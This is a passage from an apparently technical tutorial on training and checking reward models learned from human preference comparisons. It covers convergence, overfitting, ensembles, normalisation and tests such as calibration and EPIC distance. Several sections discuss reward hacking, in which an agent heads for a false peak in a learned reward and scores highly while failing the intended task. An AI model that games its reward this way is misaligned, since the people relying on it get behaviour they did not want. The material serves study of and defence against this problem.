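| 5 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 316 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 labels, waves up to frequency 5 produce false ripples almost as large as the ridge itself, and an agent may head for the top of a ripple instead of the ridge's crest. Waves up to frequency 10 do worse than a constant reward. With 100,000 labels, waves up to frequency 5 are the best choice in the table. A network trained for a limited time wouldn't fit all the waves equally well, so its ripples should be smaller, but too wide a range of frequencies would still risk producing them. In fluid dynamics, *Using Gradient to Boost the Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes too wide a spread of frequencies as a form of overfitting that produces noisy results.

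Starting with plain inputs or a small $\sigma$, and increasing $\sigma$ only if this improves predictions on fresh labels, is safer. If someone knows where a sharp boundary lies, adding an input for which side a state is on takes far fewer labels. For the narrow strip, this could mean fitting a single coefficient instead of thousands of waves.

### Activation, input scaling and output range

The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, determines what the network does far from the data. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at folds, and Rahaman and colleagues note that it can grow linearly without limit. Outside the labelled region it continues with the slope it had at the boundary, which is how a network trained only on the left half of the ridge could send an agent to the right edge. Units with a tanh activation, an S-shaped curve between −1 and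 1, level off instead, which limits the reward far from the data but doesn't make it correct there.

Bewley and colleagues used leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs so that a unit never stops learning entirely. It's also important to keep the constant that each unit adds to its weighted sum. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks* shows that two-layer networks without these constants can't represent certain simple, low-frequency functions.

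Input scaling matters because networks and Gaussian processes are sensitive to the units of their inputs. Suppose a cart's position ranges over 4 metres and its pole's angle over 0.4 radians. With the same $\theta$ for both coordinates, a Gaussian process treats the whole range of the angle like a tenth of the track, and assumes that the reward barely changes over it. A network has the same problem, because a change in reward across the range of the angle is ten times as steep as the same change across the track. Rescaling every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, as Sun and colleagues assume in their theory, removes this difference. An angle that can turn full circle is better represented by its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together. Trees don't need scaling, because their splits depend only on the order of the values.

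Bounding the output stops false peaks from growing without limit. One way is to set $\hat r(x) = B\tanh(g(x))$, where $g(x)$ is the network's unbounded output, which keeps every reward between $-B$ and $B$. If $B$ is too small, though, the model can't represent strong preferences. With $B = 1$, it can predict at most an 88% preference for one state over another. If people choose the best state over the worst 99% of the time, $B$ has to be at least 2.3 to match that rate.

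A bound that is only just large enough also flattens the top of the reward. After centring, the ridge's rewards lie between −1 and 1. With $B = 1.05$, the tanh curve is only about a tenth as steep at the crest as in the middle of the range, so a change in $g$ hardly changes the reward there and the best states become hard to tell apart. With $B = 2$, the curve is three quarters as steep at the crest as in the middle. A bound of about twice the largest distance expected between a reward and the centre is therefore a reasonable start.

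When rewards span a wide range, the highest ones are uncertain even without a bound on the reward. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing options with fairly similar rewards, because small errors in a probability near 0 or 1 cause large errors in the reward. If the estimated probability is one percentage point too low, the estimated reward difference is off by 0.04 for two options with equal rewards, but by about 0.9 when the true difference is 5.

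With error-free labels, scaling up all the rewards keeps lowering the loss, so the rewards have no natural scale. Bewley and colleagues therefore divide the network's outputs by their standard deviation over the collected data after each update. They also shift the outputs to give all the rewards on these data the same sign. In the landing task they make the rewards negative, because episodes usually end in success and positive rewards would encourage the agent to stay in the air.

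## Training the model until it converges

Suppose the ridge example has 1,000 labels on random pairs, and the reward model is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set aside 200 labels at random and train on the other 800. If a state or segment occurs in several labels, keep all of those labels on the same side of the split.
2. Scale the inputs, using the mean and standard deviation of the training states. For the unit square, this means subtracting about 0.5 from each coordinate and dividing by about 0.29.
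3. Draw 64 training labels. Run the winner and the loser of each label through the same network, with the same weights, to get two rewards.
4. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss from each difference and average over the 64 labels.
5. Compute how this average changes with each weight and move all the weights one step, for example with Adam and a learning rate of 0.001.
6. After 13 steps the network has seen every training label once, which is called an *epoch* or a pass. Compute the loss and accuracy on the held-out labels, and save the weights if they are the best so far.
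7. Stop after, say, 50 passes without improvement and restore the saved weights.

The held-out labels have now helped choose the weights, so the final test needs labels that played no part in training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) kept separate validation and test sets for this reason. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) split its data by person, so that a model couldn't do well on held-out labels by learning individual people's tastes.

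On the ridge, the held-out loss can fall only from 0.693 to about 0.623, and with 200 held-out labels its standard error is about 0.025. Comparing two sets of weights on the same labels is more precise, but a model with a centred error of 0.2 has a loss only 0.009 higher than the true ridge, with a standard error also of 0.009. The held-out curve can show that training has gone badly wrong, but it can't identify the exact best pass. Cross-validation helps by holding out each tenth of the labels in turn. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses it to choose the number of updates for a model that gets worse after too many.

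Four different problems can produce confusing curves:

| Problem | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps, or steps too small | Still falling | Falls with it | May already be high | More steps or a higher learning rate |
| Steps too large | Jumps up and down | Jumps with it | Jumps | A lower learning rate, scaled inputs |
| Labels the model can order perfectly | Falls towards 0 | Often rises | Steady or rising | Limit or normalise the scale, stop on accuracy |
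| Memorised noise | Falls below the true reward's loss | Rises | Falls | Stop earlier, more labels |

### Too few steps

Suppose the network's reward function already has the right shape and the network only has to learn the ridge's height, starting from zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, it reaches about 14% of the right height after 1,000 steps, and the loss is still 0.67. With a learning rate of 0.1, it comes within 1% of the right height in fewer than 500 steps. Accuracy doesn't reveal that the first run is undertrained, because even a very low ridge orders every pair correctly.

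imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for a Python library of that name, gives a real example. A simulated labeller compares 100-step segments of a swinging pendulum. On the first 20 labels, the network starts with a loss of 3.79 and an accuracy of 15%. The loss starts far above 0.693 because an untrained network's small differences add up over 100 steps. After 12 passes, the loss is 0.227 and the accuracy 85%. Later rounds add labels and train for three passes each. With 200 labels, the loss is 0.114, while the true reward has a loss of only 0.008 on the same labels.

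So the network could still fit these labels much better, and more passes would be the first thing to try. But the tutorial logs only the training loss, so we couldn't tell if the network started to overfit during the extra passes.

A network's loss can stay close to 0.693 for some time before its units start to fold in useful places, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that training has finished. The theorems about network size don't prove it either. Sun and colleagues prove their error bound only for networks whose loss is close enough to the lowest the network can reach, and they call it unrealistic to expect training to find the minimum itself.

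### Steps that are too large

Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a weight by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. If $\eta c$ is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If it is 1.9, the weight overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. If it is above 2, each step makes the error larger.

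The curvature grows with the square of the inputs, so larger inputs require a smaller learning rate. For a linear reward on the unit square with nearly even answers, the largest stable learning rate is about 48. If one coordinate ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, the limit would be 0.000048. At that rate, the other coordinate's weight would need about 500,000 steps to cover two thirds of the distance to its best value, so no single learning rate would suit both weights. Long segments have a similar effect because their summed inputs are larger.

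The loss on batches of 64 labels will look jagged even when training goes well, because its standard error is about 0.044, more than half of the total improvement available on the ridge. The loss on all 800 training labels is a better guide. If it repeatedly jumps up, the steps are too large, and dividing the learning rate by 3 or 10 is a quick test.

Many people also reduce the learning rate during training, so that early steps are fast and late ones precise. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a reward model trained this way in two stages. The learning rate peaked at 0.00004 in the first stage, with batches of 1,024, and at 0.000003 in the second, with batches of 16. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the slope, so they generally need smaller steps.

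### Labels the model can order perfectly

With a single label, training never converges. Let $d$ be the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. The loss and its slope are

$$\log(1 + e^{-d}), \qquad -\frac{1}{1 + e^{d}}.$$

The slope is negative for every $d$, so a larger difference is always better and there is no minimum. If gradient descent can adjust both rewards freely, it changes the difference by

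$$d \leftarrow d + \frac{2\eta}{1 + e^{d}}.$$

Once $d$ is large, this adds about $2\eta e^{-d}$ per step, so after $t$ steps $d$ is about $\log(2\eta t)$. Starting from equal rewards with $\eta = 0.5$:

| Steps | Reward difference | Predicted chance of the same answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

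The loss keeps falling by a factor of ten, but the model learns nothing new after the first step.

The same thing happens with many labels if the data are *separable*, meaning that the model can order every pair as the labeller did. Doubling all the rewards then lowers the loss on every label, and a network can do this by doubling the weights of its last layer.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this case. For a linear model and a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

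$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every label a winning difference of at least 1. In other words, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the one that makes the smallest winning difference as large as possible for weights of a given length. The training loss falls like $1/t$, while the direction approaches its limit only like $1/\log t$. The theorem applies directly to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features.

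The final direction is often a good one. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee good predictions on new data for linear models that separate the training data by a wide gap. So further training can improve the order of the rewards even when the training loss is almost zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that this improvement can be much faster when the steps grow as the gradients shrink. Adam also enlarges its steps this way, but Soudry and colleagues found that it settled on a different direction.

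Held-out loss is misleading here because it can rise while the model orders every held-out pair as before. Suppose a model orders 95% of held-out pairs correctly and predicts a reward difference of magnitude 2.9 for every pair. Its loss is 0.20. If training stretches every difference to 10, the loss rises to 0.50. The increase comes from the 5% of pairs the model orders incorrectly. Soudry and colleagues prove that held-out loss must eventually grow like $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, if the direction the weights converge to gets even one held-out example wrong.

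They saw the same pattern when they trained a network to classify small photographs:

| Passes | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have given a worse classifier, so Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate instead. For a reward model, another simple test is to multiply all the rewards by one number, chosen to minimise the held-out loss. If this removes most of the increase in that loss, the model had mainly become overconfident.

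The theorem covers only special cases, such as training one layer of a network while the pattern of active ReLU units stays fixed. But training pushes up the scale of any network whose last layer can grow, for the same reason. This growth is most likely to matter when a program supplies error-free labels, as in many simulated control tasks.

One option's learned reward can also diverge when the labels as a whole aren't separable. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first two 1,000 times, which is enough to measure the difference between their rewards well, but they compare the first and third only once. That single answer pushes the third option's learned reward towards minus infinity if the third option loses, and towards plus infinity if it wins, which happens 27% of the time. When it wins, an agent that maximizes the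 learned reward picks the third option and has a regret of 1.

In a continuous space, the network's shared weights usually prevent it from fitting a separate extreme reward to each label, but a very flexible network can come close to doing so.

### Memorised noise

With noisy labels, the training loss can fall too far, because a large network can fit labels that contradict the true reward. If it has $p$ free coefficients and many more labels than coefficients, the calculation behind the rule of thumb gives

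$$\text{training loss} \approx 0.623 - \frac{p}{2N}, \qquad \text{held-out loss} \approx 0.623 + \frac{p}{2N}.$$

With 800 labels and 80 coefficients, the training loss is 0.573 and the held-out loss is 0.673. Above about 112 coefficients, or one for every seven labels, the held-out loss exceeds 0.693 and the model predicts worse than a coin toss. The gap between the two losses is about $p/N$, so multiplying it by the number of training labels gives a rough estimate of how many coefficients the network is effectively using.

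Held-out accuracy distinguishes memorised label noise from a growing reward scale, because only memorised noise puts pairs in the wrong order. The two often occur together, since a network that has memorised every noisy label orders all its training pairs as labelled, and its reward scale can then grow without limit.

Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation in reward models built on a language model with a billion parameters. They trained 25 models on different subsets of the labels, with each label in 20 of the subsets. For each label, they compared the probability that models trained with and without it gave to the person's answer. The models memorised many pairs that people had found easy, with large differences between the two ratings. The researchers had expected a good model to predict such pairs without having seen them, and to memorise difficult or controversial ones. Memorisation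 can therefore affect more than wrong labels, and can produce very confident predictions on training pairs that the model should have been able to infer from others.

### How many passes are safe

Practitioners have often trained language-model reward models for only one pass over the data, and several studies support this. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on simulated Bradley–Terry labels, and the held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), held-out performance stopped improving after the first pass. *Command A* reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. Verhoeven and colleagues also got their best results after one pass. After three passes, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one data set and from 72% to 69% on the other.

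Other studies found little or no harm from training for more than one pass. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy usually peaked after one or two passes and hadn't fallen significantly after five. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues chose the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those models had trained for two passes. Several models trained for more than one pass also worked well when used to train a language model.

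The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhu and colleagues tracked loss, while *A Long Way to Go* tracked accuracy, and overconfidence raises loss without affecting accuracy. That can't explain the results of Verhoeven and colleagues, though, because accuracy fell in their study.

None of these numbers is a safe limit for a small network. A pass through millions of labels can contain thousands of steps, but a pass through 800 labels in batches of 64 contains only 13, so 500 steps of training would take about 38 passes. A large pretrained network can also memorise a label after seeing it once or twice, while a small one may need many more steps to learn even the broad shape of the reward. For a reward model over a few coordinates, it's better to count steps and check the held-out curves than to copy the number of passes used for language models.

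### Why different seeds disagree

Training the same network again with a different seed usually gives a similar reward where labels are dense and a different one where they are sparse. For a linear reward, each training step changes the weights by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\phi(\text{winner}) - \phi(\text{loser})\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the observed answer. Every step is therefore a multiple of the feature difference for some labelled pair. If a direction in the weights has no effect on any labelled difference, no step ever changes it. It keeps its random initial value after ten steps or ten million.

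If no label compares a point on one side of the square with a point on the other, how much higher the reward is on one side than on the other is such a direction. Training a network also changes the reward in places without labels, but the result there depends on where the random initial weights put the network's folds.

Sparse regions become harder to avoid as the number of coordinates rises. Suppose we divide each side of the space into eight and label 1,000 random pairs. In two dimensions, almost all of the 64 cells contain a labelled state. In three dimensions, about 2% of the 512 cells are empty, and in four dimensions, 61% of the 4,096 cells are empty. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train a model that predicts an environment's behaviour, found that the model's uncertainty was concentrated where the original data gave poor coverage.

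When the labels are separable, however, the weights they affect grow like $\log t$, so the weights they don't affect become relatively less important. Different linear models therefore slowly become more similar once their rewards are normalised. Halving the remaining difference requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The difference shrinks only because every model's normalised weight in the undetermined direction approaches zero, whatever the true value is.

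Agreement between networks trained from different seeds can also be misleading where there are plenty of labels. The networks are all trained on the same labeling mistakes, so they may learn the same false bump. ReLU networks trained only on the left half of the ridge will also tend to make the same mistake on the right half, whatever their seeds.

### Weight penalties and soft labels

Adding a weight penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$ to the loss gives separable labels a finite solution. For a single label with two free rewards, the reward difference that minimises the loss is 2.1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.9 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.8 with $\lambda = 0.001$. The penalty therefore sets the reward scale, rather than the labels. With noisy labels, the penalty also discourages the sharp bends that a network needs to memorise wrong labels, but too strong a penalty flattens the real ridge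 as well.

A penalty also makes different seeds agree more. In a linear model, it shrinks every undetermined weight to zero, whatever its initial value. The agreement can make the reward look better determined, even though there is no new information about the regions without labels. Comparing seeds without a penalty shows more accurately what the labels determine.

According to Soudry and colleagues, earlier work had shown that a vanishingly small penalty leads a linear model to the same direction as gradient descent without a penalty. This result only describes the limit, so it doesn't show which penalty works best for a reward network. Choosing that penalty requires comparing candidates on held-out labels.

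*Command A* limits the scale of the rewards with soft labels, treating reliable preferences as 99.9% certain instead of 100%, and reliable ties as 50%. For one pair, the best reward difference is then $\log(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$ instead of infinity. But soft labels don't make the sizes of the rewards right, because the target is the same for a slight preference as for a strong one. If A beats B and B beats C, each by 6.9, then A beats C by 13.8, but the target for that pair is also 6.9, so no rewards can match all three targets exactly.

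Zhu and colleagues soften labels gradually by replacing each one, after every pass, with a mixture of its old value and the model's current prediction. The model learns the reward differences between frequently compared options before their labels have changed much, while the labels of rarely compared options drift towards 50%. In their tests with networks, the held-out loss kept falling where ordinary training had begun to overfit. However, the only resting point in their simplified equations is a reward difference of zero, so if the labels soften too quickly, the model loses real preferences as well.

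### Early stopping

Early stopping relies on gradient descent learning broad patterns first. Zhu and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If all options start with equal rewards, a single gradient step gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses.

In the example with three options, the first would win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and lose 269. After one step, the first option's score is about 462, the second's is about −462, and the third's is either 1 or −1. The first option has the highest score whichever way its single comparison with the third went, but the sizes of the scores are meaningless. The second and third options have the same true reward, and the second scores far lower only because people compared it more often.

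Stopping early therefore favours options with many comparisons. This protects an agent from a state that won once by luck, but early stopping can't distinguish such a state from a good one that people rarely compared, so the agent also overlooks the good one.

The method also leaves fewer labels for training. Holding out 200 of 1,000 raises the centred error by about 12% for a model with a fixed number of coefficients. Finding a good number of steps with the other 800 and then retraining on all 1,000 for that many steps can recover this loss.

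### Normalising the rewards

After training, people often subtract the mean reward over a fixed set of states and divide by the standard deviation. The ridge then runs from about −1.7 to 1.7 instead of 0 to 2. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes normalisation as common practice for keeping policy training stable. Normalisation makes rewards from different seeds comparable and prevents an arbitrary reward scale from changing the size of the agent's updates.

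Normalisation doesn't change the order of any two states, so it can't repair a wrong reward. It also removes the scale that can be inferred from Bradley–Terry noise. A false peak can badly distort the normalised reward. If 0.25% of the states have a false reward of 100, the standard deviation is about 5 and the whole ridge shrinks to a height of 0.4, while the agent still goes to the false peak.

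The zero point of the rewards can drift during training even if the differences between them are fine. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, reward scores grew noticeably as training continued, but the difference between preferred and rejected responses stayed largely the same. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they don't penalise this drift. Verhoeven and colleagues add a penalty that keeps rewards centred, and subtracting the mean reward after training has much the same effect.

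### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained with different seeds on the same labels. The simplest way to combine them is to normalise their rewards and take the average. If the seeds contribute 0.03 to the squared centred error and label noise contributes 0.02, a single network has an error of √0.05, or about 0.22. Averaging five networks cuts the seeds' contribution to 0.006, so the error falls to 0.16. Adding more networks cannot bring the error below 0.14, because they all share the same noisy labels.

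Averaging is particularly useful against false peaks caused by random initial weights. If each of five networks has a false peak of height 3 at a different place where the true reward is near zero, the average has five peaks of height 0.6, and the agent goes to the true peak. A more cautious agent can use the lowest of the five rewards at each state, or subtract a multiple of their spread from the average. This keeps it away from states where the networks disagree, including some that may be good. If a wrong label causes the same peak in every network, none of these methods removes it.

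An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as a single network, which is still little computation when each network has only three inputs. Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from larger models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes them because a language model's true performance often improves at first and then falls as it is trained on a learned reward. In *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), which trains reward models for image generation, ensembles or additional artificial data generally did better than a single network. The best method combined resampling with more data, so it's unclear how much the ensemble contributed.

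### Labels, steps and parameters

"Training at a larger scale" can mean using more labels, taking more steps or giving the network more parameters, and these solve different problems.

| What increases | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Memorised noise, and disagreement between seeds where the new labels fall | A network that is too small, or training that stops too early |
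| Steps | Training that stops too early | Noise in the labels, and regions without labels |
| Parameters | A network that can't represent the reward | Noise in the labels, and regions without labels |

More steps also tend to worsen memorisation and the growth of the reward scale. A larger network makes both more likely unless training stops in time. More labels can end the growth of the scale if some contradict each other, but error-free labels won't, however many there are. The 20,000 steps in the 2022 forum experiment with short lists measure computing time, not how many preferences the network needed.

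These quantities are easy to confuse when they change together. *RENEW* had a fixed budget of 10,000 labels and used each label once. For each starting state, it generated several possible next states and compared the best with all the others. With two candidates, each step used about 64 labels, which allowed 156 steps. With eight candidates, each step used seven times as many labels, which allowed only 22 steps. Losing those steps hurt more than the richer comparisons helped. More passes over the labels or smaller batches might have recovered some of the difference without requiring new labels.

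## Checking whether the learned reward can be trusted

Some checks on a learned reward take seconds and others take days of computing, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones. A reward that fails on held-out pairs isn't worth training an agent on, but one that passes may still be badly wrong in places those pairs rarely cover.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Suppose a reward model orders 320 of 400 held-out pairs as the labeller did. Its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

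$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. With 100 labels the standard error is four points, and getting it down to one point takes 1,600.

400 labels are easily enough to distinguish this model from a coin toss, but not from another model with 82% accuracy. Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 for separate test sets. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs come from only 30 clips, each clip appears about 27 times on average, and the real uncertainty is larger.

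Whether 80% is a good result depends on the noise in the labels. On the ridge, even the true reward agrees with only 65% of Bradley–Terry labels, so no model can reliably do better. With real people the ceiling is unknown, but we can estimate it by having a second person label the same pairs. If the two agree on a share $A$ of the pairs, and they share the same preferences but make independent errors, then

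$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

On the ridge, two labellers would agree 57% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 57% and 68%. If two people agree on 68% of pairs, the ceiling is at most 80%, and the model with 80% accuracy has probably learned all it can about the order of such pairs. Accuracy well above the ceiling suggests that some training data leaked into the test set.

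The held-out loss has a similar limit, 0.623 on the ridge, so a model with a loss of 0.643 can improve by only 0.02.

### Calibration and extreme rewards

A model is *calibrated* if people choose the first option in about 70% of the pairs for which it predicts 70%. The usual test is to sort held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs in which people chose the first option. With 400 labels in five bins, each share has a standard error of about five percentage points.

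The earlier test for overconfidence, which multiplies all the rewards by one fitted number, uses the labels more efficiently. If the learned ridge is twice as high as it should be, the best multiplier is 0.5, and 400 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07. But the test doesn't show which states have the wrong reward.

Both checks also miss small regions. Of 400 random pairs on the square, only about two include a state from the corner patch with the false peak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on a subgroup of cases or labellers. It recommends also monitoring the examples with extreme rewards.

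Searching the learned reward for false peaks is easy when the space has few coordinates. A grid with 41 points per side has 1,681 points in two dimensions and 2.8 million in four, and a small network can evaluate either quickly. Such a grid hits every box-shaped false peak with sides of 0.05. A person can then judge whether the highest-scoring states are really good, which takes a handful of labels. In ten dimensions the grid has too many points to evaluate, so the search has to follow the slope of the reward from many starting points.

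### How low error can lead to high regret

Fluri and colleagues' argument that a low error on the data doesn't guarantee low regret is easy to follow on the ridge:

1. Pick a small patch at the left or right edge, where the true reward is below 0.2. Let $q$ be the share of the data that falls in it.
2. Leave the learned reward equal to the true one everywhere else, but raise it to 2.1 inside the patch.
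3. The average absolute error is now about $2q$. For a patch with sides of 0.05 and uniformly distributed data, that is only 0.005.
4. The patch has the highest learned reward in the square, so an agent that can go anywhere goes there. Its regret is about 1.9, close to the worst possible.

Spreading the data differently can't protect every patch. The two edge strips contain 40 separate patches of this size, so at least one gets no more than a fortieth of the data. In three dimensions there are 800 patches, and in four there are 16,000. A thousand labels involve only 2,000 states, so in four dimensions most patches would contain none of those states.

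The same arithmetic explains why a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret when there are finitely many states. A false peak like this one adds about $2q$ to the average error, so an average error well below $2q$ for the least-covered patch rules out such a peak. In a continuous space patches can be arbitrarily small, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how steeply the learned reward can rise.

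This can happen, but gradient descent has no particular tendency to produce the worst false peak. However, an agent searches for the highest learned reward, so it will find a false peak if there is one.

### Accuracy on the states the agent will visit

The next check is to measure accuracy and calibration where the reward will be used. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the optimised policy's data the *reward-model generalization gap*. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that a reward model must stay reliable in the regions that optimisation reaches, and that accuracy on existing labels doesn't show that it will.

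The check is to train a rough agent on the learned reward, record the states it visits, and ask people to compare each one with a state from ordinary behaviour. Comparing the agent's states with each other would reveal little in the false-peak example, because they all lie in the patch and have nearly the same learned reward. Against random states, the model predicts that people will choose the patch 87% of the time, but they choose it only about 30% of the time. Twenty labels are enough to notice the difference, because people choose the patch in about six comparisons instead of the roughly 17 predicted.

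Detecting subtler problems takes more labels. If accuracy is around 80% and each set has 400 labels, the gap between the two accuracies has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. The check covers only the states this agent found, and a stronger agent may find others, so it's worth repeating after each round of policy training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same kind of pair to correct a reward. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward while failing at the intended task. The method starts with a hand-written reward, trains a policy on it, and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. A network then learns a correction to add to the reward. Its loss keeps the correction small where the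 original reward already ranks the pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the rejected trajectory's reward over raising the preferred one's.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. That result is more encouraging than the one from Tien and colleagues, who tried to fix a reward with labels on new behaviour and failed. The reference policy may explain the difference, but so may the hand-written starting reward, which already included much of the correct reward.

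A reward model that predicts preferences better doesn't always produce a better agent, as the experiments with PreferenceEKF showed. Zhou and Biyik say this inconsistency is known to occur in both control and language tasks.

### Agreement between seeds

This check needs no held-out labels. It involves training five networks with different seeds, normalising their rewards, and calculating the standard deviation across the networks at each point of a grid. With two coordinates, the result is a map; with more, one can plot two at a time and average over the rest.

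After normalisation, the reward has a standard deviation of 1 over the space. A spread of 0.1 at some state means the networks trained from different seeds give nearly the same reward there, while a spread near 1 means their rewards differ about as much as unrelated rewards would. A standard deviation estimated from five networks is only accurate to within about 35%, so a region with three times the spread of its neighbours is worth investigating, but a difference of 1.2 times could be noise.

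Average rewards over large regions are also worth checking. If models trained with different seeds give the reward the same shape on each side of a gap but differ on which side is higher, the comparisons connect the two sides poorly, and labeling a few dozen pairs that span the gap should help.

The map doesn't show errors that all the networks share. Training each network on its own random resample of the labels shows some of the uncertainty due to noise. Comparing different kinds of model, such as a network and a Gaussian process, can show some of the extrapolation errors.

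### A learning curve from the existing labels

Researchers can fit the model on a quarter, a half and all of the training labels, and test each fit on the same held-out pairs. The results show whether more labels of the same kind would help, before anyone pays for them.

Take a model of the ridge with 40 free coefficients. Its held-out loss exceeds the minimum of 0.623 by about $40/(2N)$. The accuracies in the table assume independent, normally distributed errors in the learned rewards:

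| Training labels | Held-out loss | Accuracy against the true reward | Agreement with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.703 | 75% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.663 | 80% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 85% | 64% |

The loss is the most useful column because agreement with noisy labels rises by only four points, even though the model gets much better at ordering states. With 400 held-out labels, that agreement has a standard error of 2.4 points. The last drop in loss, from 0.663 to 0.643, has a standard error of about 0.009, which is small enough to distinguish a steep curve from a flat one but too large for a precise forecast. Repeating the smaller fits on several random subsets makes the curve smoother.

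The last drop also indicates how much improvement remains. If the excess loss halves with every doubling of the labels, as it does for a fixed number of coefficients, the remaining improvement equals the last drop, here 0.02. If the excess loss shrinks at the grid's rate for a reward with bounded slope in two dimensions, each doubling divides it by only 1.4, and the remaining improvement is 2.4 times the last drop.

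If the curve is flat and the held-out loss is close to the noise minimum, the model has learned all it can from these pairs. If the training and held-out losses both stay well above the minimum, more labels won't help. The network may be too small, training may have stopped too early, or people's preferences may not follow any single reward. Training for more steps and then trying a larger network distinguishes the first two causes, and asking repeated questions about triples of states tests for the third.

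A learning curve can't reveal regions that the pairs don't cover, because every subset comes from the same source. If all the pairs come from the left half of the ridge, the curve will flatten even though the learned reward on the right half is still a guess.

### Distance to a known reward

In a simulation, we can choose the true reward, generate labels from it without asking people, and measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. This tests whether the number of labels, the network and the training procedure are sufficient to recover a reward of this kind, but not whether people's real preferences have that form.

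Plain squared error is a poor measure of the distance between rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying the ridge reward by ten gives a centred error of 5.2 but leaves the best states unchanged. One hundredth of the ridge reward differs from its own negative by only 0.012, but an agent maximising the first goes to the crest, while an agent maximising the second goes to the edge. For rewards on steps, potential shaping can also add any amount of squared error without changing the best behaviour.

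Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove these harmless differences before comparing. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces a reward $R(s, a, s')$, for action $a$ leading from state $s$ to $s'$, with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

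where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions. If shaping adds $-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, it adds the same amount to the average of $R(s,A,S')$, which the formula subtracts. The term $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

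It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. For an agent that only picks a state, shaping does not apply, and the correlation between the two rewards is enough to compare them.

The choice of sample is crucial. On the unit square with uniformly random states, the ridge with the false peak has a distance of only 0.12 from the true ridge. If half the sample comes from the patch where the agent ends up, the distance is 0.85. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove contains this dependence:

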